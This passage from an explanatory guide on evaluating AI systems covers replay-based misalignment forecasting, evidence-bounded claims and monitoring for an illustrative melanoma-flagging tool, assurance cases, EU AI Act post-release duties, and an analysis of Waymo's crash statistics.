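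Replays are a poor way to find rare failures. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages, so testers still need to try to provoke serious failures. The method also tests only one reply at a time, so it can miss problems that build up over a long conversation.

A company launching its first product has no conversations of its own to replay. If the product is a general chatbot, public collections of conversations can partly replace them. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) proposes these collections for outside evaluators who can't see a developer's private data. With 100,000 conversations from WildChat, one such collection, the average forecast in OpenAI's study was wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

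Public chats would be little use for testing the letter assistant, so its provider would have to start with the practices' past referrals and then run a silent trial. Even those referrals may stop being representative, because GPs may start writing shorter notes once they find that the assistant can turn a few words into a full letter.

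## Recording what was shown and checking that it still holds

When testing ends, the provider has to write down what the results support. It can greatly overstate them with one careless sentence in a brochure. After release, it has to keep checking that the results still hold, because patients, cameras and habits change.

### Writing a claim no wider than its evidence

A weak claim about the lesion tool would be "Our AI detects skin cancer with 95% accuracy." The table compares this claim with a sound one based on the same test. All figures for the tool in this section are invented.

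| Part of the claim | Weak version | Sound version |
|---|---|---|
| System version | "Our AI" | Version 2.1, at the cut-off used in the released product |
| Purpose | "Detects skin cancer" | Flags possible melanomas for a GP, who decides on referral |
| Population | Not stated | Adults photographed at 30 general practices in 2024 and 2025 |
| Conditions | Not stated | GPs and nurses took the pictures with the practice's own camera |
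| Metric | "95% accuracy" | Flagged 285 of 300 melanomas (95%) and left 850 of 1,000 other lesions unflagged (85%) |
| Interval and threshold | None | Lower 95% confidence bounds of 91.9% and 81.7%, against thresholds of 90% and 80% set on 12 January 2026, before the test |
| Exclusions | None | Ulcerated and previously biopsied lesions |
| Known differences from use | None | The practices were volunteers, only 20 of the melanomas were on dark skin, and the test did not measure what GPs did with the flags |

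The 95% in the weak claim is the tool's measured sensitivity. A GP could easily take it to mean that 95% of flags are right, when only about 11% would be at 2% prevalence. The term "skin cancer" is also too broad, because the test counted only melanomas as true cases. The bounds in the sound version allow for similarity between cases from the same practice. Without that allowance, the bound on sensitivity would be 92.5%.

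The full text in the right-hand column is too long for a poster. A poster could instead say, "In a test at 30 general practices, the tool flagged 95% of melanomas and 15% of other lesions." This doesn't overstate the evidence if readers can easily find the full version. The claim will still describe version 2.1 of the tool after the company releases version 2.2.

### Assurance cases

An *assurance case* is a written argument, based on evidence, for the claim that a system is good enough for a stated use. It also deals with rebuttals, which are reasons the argument might fail even if the evidence is sound. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

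For the lesion tool, the claim might be that version 2.1 finds enough melanomas for use in general practice. The evidence is the test report and the dated plan. The argument is that a panel of clinicians and patients accepted a number of misses equivalent to 90% sensitivity, that the photographs came from the kind of practice that will use the tool, and that the lower bound on sensitivity was above 90%. One rebuttal is that practices that volunteer may take better photographs than others.

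The company can answer that rebuttal by comparing blur and lighting in the test photographs with those in a sample from practices that declined. It can also narrow the claim, or record the rebuttal as unanswered. Rebuttals are the most valuable part of the case, because a large collection of favourable reports can look complete without them. Someone outside the development team should write the rebuttals, since the company wants its own case to succeed.

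An assurance case usually covers a single system. Lin and colleagues point out that safety cases, including those under UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, are arguments that one system is acceptable. These cases don't establish that the system is better than a rival or a human driver, because that requires a comparison.

### Warning signs for a reviewer

Someone reviewing a test report for a GP practice, a notified body or an authority should ask questions on finding any of these:

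- a threshold without a date, or with a date after the test
- an average without results for each important stratum
- a percentage without the number of cases behind it
- a tested version or cut-off that differs from the one on sale
- cases that disappear between collection and the final score
- a claim about patients or doctors that rests on tests of the model alone
- no record of a failed test, although Annex IV calls for all test reports
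- nothing listed under known differences between test and use

None of these proves the system is bad. For example, a company may have no failures to report because its system passed the first test. But a company that tested properly can answer the reviewer within a day from documents it already has.

### When compliance records pass for evidence

A provider can also have excellent records and still know little about how well its system works. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* separates controls, such as documents and procedures, from tests, which measure what the system does. All seven of its checks on human oversight are controls, so an assessor could complete them without watching a GP overrule the tool.

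Lin and colleagues make a related criticism of data that companies collect for regulators. Such data can be accurate and useful for spotting faults, but people then use them to compare systems, which nobody designed them to do. The researchers describe five mismatches between data and claim. Suppose the company behind the lesion tool advertises that practices reported only two missed melanomas in its first year:

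| Mismatch | Problem with the advertisement |
|---|---|
| Construct | It counts the misses people reported, while the buyer wants to know how well the tool finds melanoma |
| Exposure | Two misses among 10 melanomas would be terrible, and two among 1,000 would be excellent |
| Domain | The first customers may all own dermatoscopes |
| Capture | A GP may never learn that a patient's melanoma was missed |
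| Governance | The company decides which reports count as misses |

As a remedy, Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", which starts from the claim and specifies what data would support it, including the denominator and the setting, and who may see the data. They have not tried it out. They also describe a conflict that no contract removes, which is that the operator has both the best data and the strongest interest in the result. Excluding the operator would often make a good evaluation impossible, so they recommend open methods, outside replication and controlled access to the data.

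### What third-party assurance adds

A company can pay outsiders to assess its AI system. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) distinguish an audit, which mostly examines a finished system's results, from assurance, which also examines how people built the system and can begin much earlier. Under their method, outsiders interview everyone from managers to users, collect data and documents, and rate each stage of the work from "lagging" to "industry-leading". One possible overall grade is that the assessors had too little access to judge, so a company can't pass by refusing to share data.

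The researchers tried the method on two systems and found problems in both that an accuracy test would have missed. One system tagged business documents at a large company. Interviews with four employees revealed that managers had pushed for it partly to be seen doing something with AI, and that the intended users had hardly been consulted. The other system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. One of its users wanted to know how the model affected people but had no way to find out.

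The trial was small, and the first system had already been shut down. The researchers did not collect data on how well either model performed, so a good grade based only on interviews could itself become a compliance record that people mistake for evidence. One of the six experts consulted could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to outside assurance. PwC, an accounting firm that sells assurance services, sponsors the centre that funded the research. Third-party assurance is a good way to find out whether the right people asked the right questions, but tests are still needed to measure how well a system performs.

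### Duties after release

Article 15 of the AI Act requires consistent performance throughout a system's lifecycle, which no test before release can establish. Article 72 therefore requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and to check that it still complies with the Act. The effort should be proportionate to the risk.

The provider must base this work on a monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. Under the amended text from the Future of Life Institute, the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance on the plan, including a template. The original Act required a binding template by February 2026. The new date is three months before the high-risk duties begin for Annex III uses, so companies that wait for the guidance will have to write their plans in a hurry.

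Article 26 gives deployers their own duties. A practice using the lesion tool would have to follow the instructions for use, have trained and competent people oversee it, and make sure the input data the practice controls are relevant and sufficiently representative. It would have to monitor the tool and inform the provider where relevant. If the practice had reason to think the tool presented a risk, it would have to stop using the tool and tell the provider and the authority. It would also have to report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first.

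Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits its purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too short for the lesion tool, because a missed melanoma may come to light a year later, and a practice that kept logs only for the minimum period could no longer look up the tool's answer. The Act also doesn't clearly oblige practices to send the provider their patients' later diagnoses, so the company should require this in the contract, with a lawful basis for sharing the data.

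### Monitoring inputs, labels and samples

*Input monitoring* gives the fastest warning. The tool can record each photograph's camera type, brightness and blur, whether it rejected the photograph, and whether it flagged the lesion. The company can compare these records with the test set and notice within days that a region has switched to a new camera, but this comparison can't show whether the new camera does any harm.

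Diagnoses arrive late, and they arrive later for the melanomas the tool missed than for those it flagged, so its sensitivity looks too high at first. Suppose the tool is shown 100 melanomas in January and flags 95. Three months later, biopsies have confirmed 90 of the flagged ones, but only one of the five misses has been discovered. Sensitivity then appears to be 90 of 91, or 99%, and it will fall as the other misses are discovered. The company should compare groups of patients after the same delay, for example this January's patients after three months with last January's after three months.

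*Periodic audits* of randomly chosen unflagged photographs find some misses sooner, and dermatologists can recall any patient whose lesion worries them. At the tool's tested performance, 1,000 unflagged photographs contain about one melanoma, and they would contain about five if sensitivity fell to 80%. That difference is hard to detect in a single audit, so the company could sample extra photographs that scored just below the cut-off and weight the results to account for the oversampling.

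The company can also run the tool on a fixed set of stored photographs every week. If the answers change, something in the software has changed.

These checks are of little use unless someone decides beforehand what will trigger a retest. Obvious triggers are a new version, a new type of camera, a new group of patients, more confirmed misses than expected, and a flag rate outside set limits. Limits that are too tight cause many false alarms. A company that checks 20 regions every week makes 1,040 checks a year. If it investigates every result more than two standard errors from the expected value, chance alone will produce nearly 50 false alarms a year, compared with about three if the limit is three standard errors. Some triggers should start an inquiry, while others, such as a cluster of missed melanomas, should suspend use at once. If a change to the system counts as a "substantial modification"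 under the Act, the provider also needs a new conformity assessment.

The way people use a system can change, as well as its accuracy. The CIRCLE framework of Schwartz and colleagues has six stages: specify the context, plan the evaluation, carry it out, analyse the results, turn them into advice, and keep monitoring. Each stage produces a document that the next one uses, and monitoring leads back to the first stage. In their example of a school chatbot, software tracks usage and learning outcomes, while teachers and officials interpret them at the level of the pupil, classroom, school and district. For the lesion tool, the equivalent would be to check whether GPs still examine unflagged moles as carefully as before. The researchers warn against letting monitoring turn into constant surveillance of individuals, which GPs would have good reason to resent. The school example is only an illustration,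 so it isn't evidence that the framework works.

### A region with too many flags

At 2% prevalence, with 95% sensitivity and 85% specificity, the tool should flag about 17% of lesions. Suppose that in one region it flags 250 of the first 1,000, or 25%. The standard error is

√(0.17 × 0.83 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.2 percentage points

so the result is about seven standard errors too high. If the photographs came from 20 practices whose results resemble one another as much as in the earlier examples, the 1,000 are worth only about 290, and the gap shrinks to 3.6 standard errors. Chance is still a poor explanation.

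The flag rate reveals that something is different, but it can't distinguish between the possible causes. With prevalence *p*,

flag rate = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)

If only the prevalence differs, it would have to be 12.5%. That could happen if GPs there photograph only moles that already worry them, in which case the tool would be working as intended. If only the specificity differs, it has fallen from 85% to about 76%, perhaps because of a new camera, and the extra flags are false alarms. Both could also differ.

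Dermatologists can help separate these explanations by examining 50 of the flagged patients. About 24 of them should have melanoma if prevalence is the cause, and about 4 if specificity is. Meanwhile, the company can check whether the excess comes from one practice, one camera or one date. It should not raise the cut-off until it knows the cause, because if the melanomas are real, a higher cut-off would miss more of them.

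A normal flag rate is weak evidence that the tool still works. If its sensitivity fell from 95% to 50%, the flag rate would drop only from 16.6% to 15.7%, less than one standard error in a sample of 1,000 photographs. The company would need about 15,000 photographs for the drop to reach three standard errors. Input monitoring can therefore miss a loss of sensitivity, the most dangerous failure, which only diagnoses and audits will find.

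### What Waymo's crash data can show

Some evidence comes only from large-scale use. Waymo updated its crash comparison in September 2026, with data up to June. It covers all 271.3 million driverless miles, in five urban areas, and counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Waymo gives these rates per million miles:

| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
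| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |

The first row corresponds to about 3 serious crashes, compared with 58 expected at the benchmark rate. No test before release could have produced that comparison. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million miles that found 80% fewer injury crashes. But at today's benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only one or two serious crashes over that distance, far too few to compare serious crash rates.

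Waymo's advantage is smaller in front-to-rear crashes than at intersections. Its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, against an expected 404, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, against an expected 169. The published counts don't show in how many of those 88 another driver ran into the Waymo.

Results for single cities need more caution. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would be expected to have only about two over the 8.6 million miles it drove there. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have had no serious crashes over that distance about 15% of the time.

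The human benchmark is the part most open to dispute. Waymo adjusts it for where in each city its cars drive, and raises it for injury crashes because about 32% of them go unreported to the police. Without the second adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) argues that unreported crashes make the cars "likely even safer" than the figures suggest. That is a fair point about serious injuries and airbag deployments, but Waymo's figure for injury crashes already corrects for underreporting.

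Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. The cities get no significant snow, and the benchmark leaves out freeways. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) add that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. The figures are strong evidence about driving on those streets, but not about driving on a freeway in a blizzard.

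The best independent check comes from IIHS, the US road safety institute, which studied crashes from 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed hundreds of redundant records, then discarded about a quarter of the reported crashes for reasons such as automation being switched off. That left 736 crashes across all companies, of which they judged only 22% serious enough for an ordinary driver to report. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

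In San Francisco, IIHS found a reduction of only 35%, while Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes there. The two figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and use different benchmarks. Across all cities, the two sources report similar reductions in injury crashes, 81% and 82%. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* also reports fewer insurance claims than for human drivers overall, with 88% fewer for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury. The reductions are only slightly smaller compared with drivers of the newest cars. Waymo took part in that research with the reinsurer Swiss Re, so that study is less independent than the IIHS one.

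Even IIHS depended on Waymo for mileage, which the federal crash reports omit and Waymo's competitors don't publish. IIHS concludes that the federal data are not good enough for continuous monitoring as these fleets grow. Lin and colleagues add that information not collected from the start may be impossible to recover later. The company behind the lesion tool should therefore count every photograph by camera, practice and version from the first day of release, because without those counts it will never be able to calculate the rate of missed melanomas per photograph.
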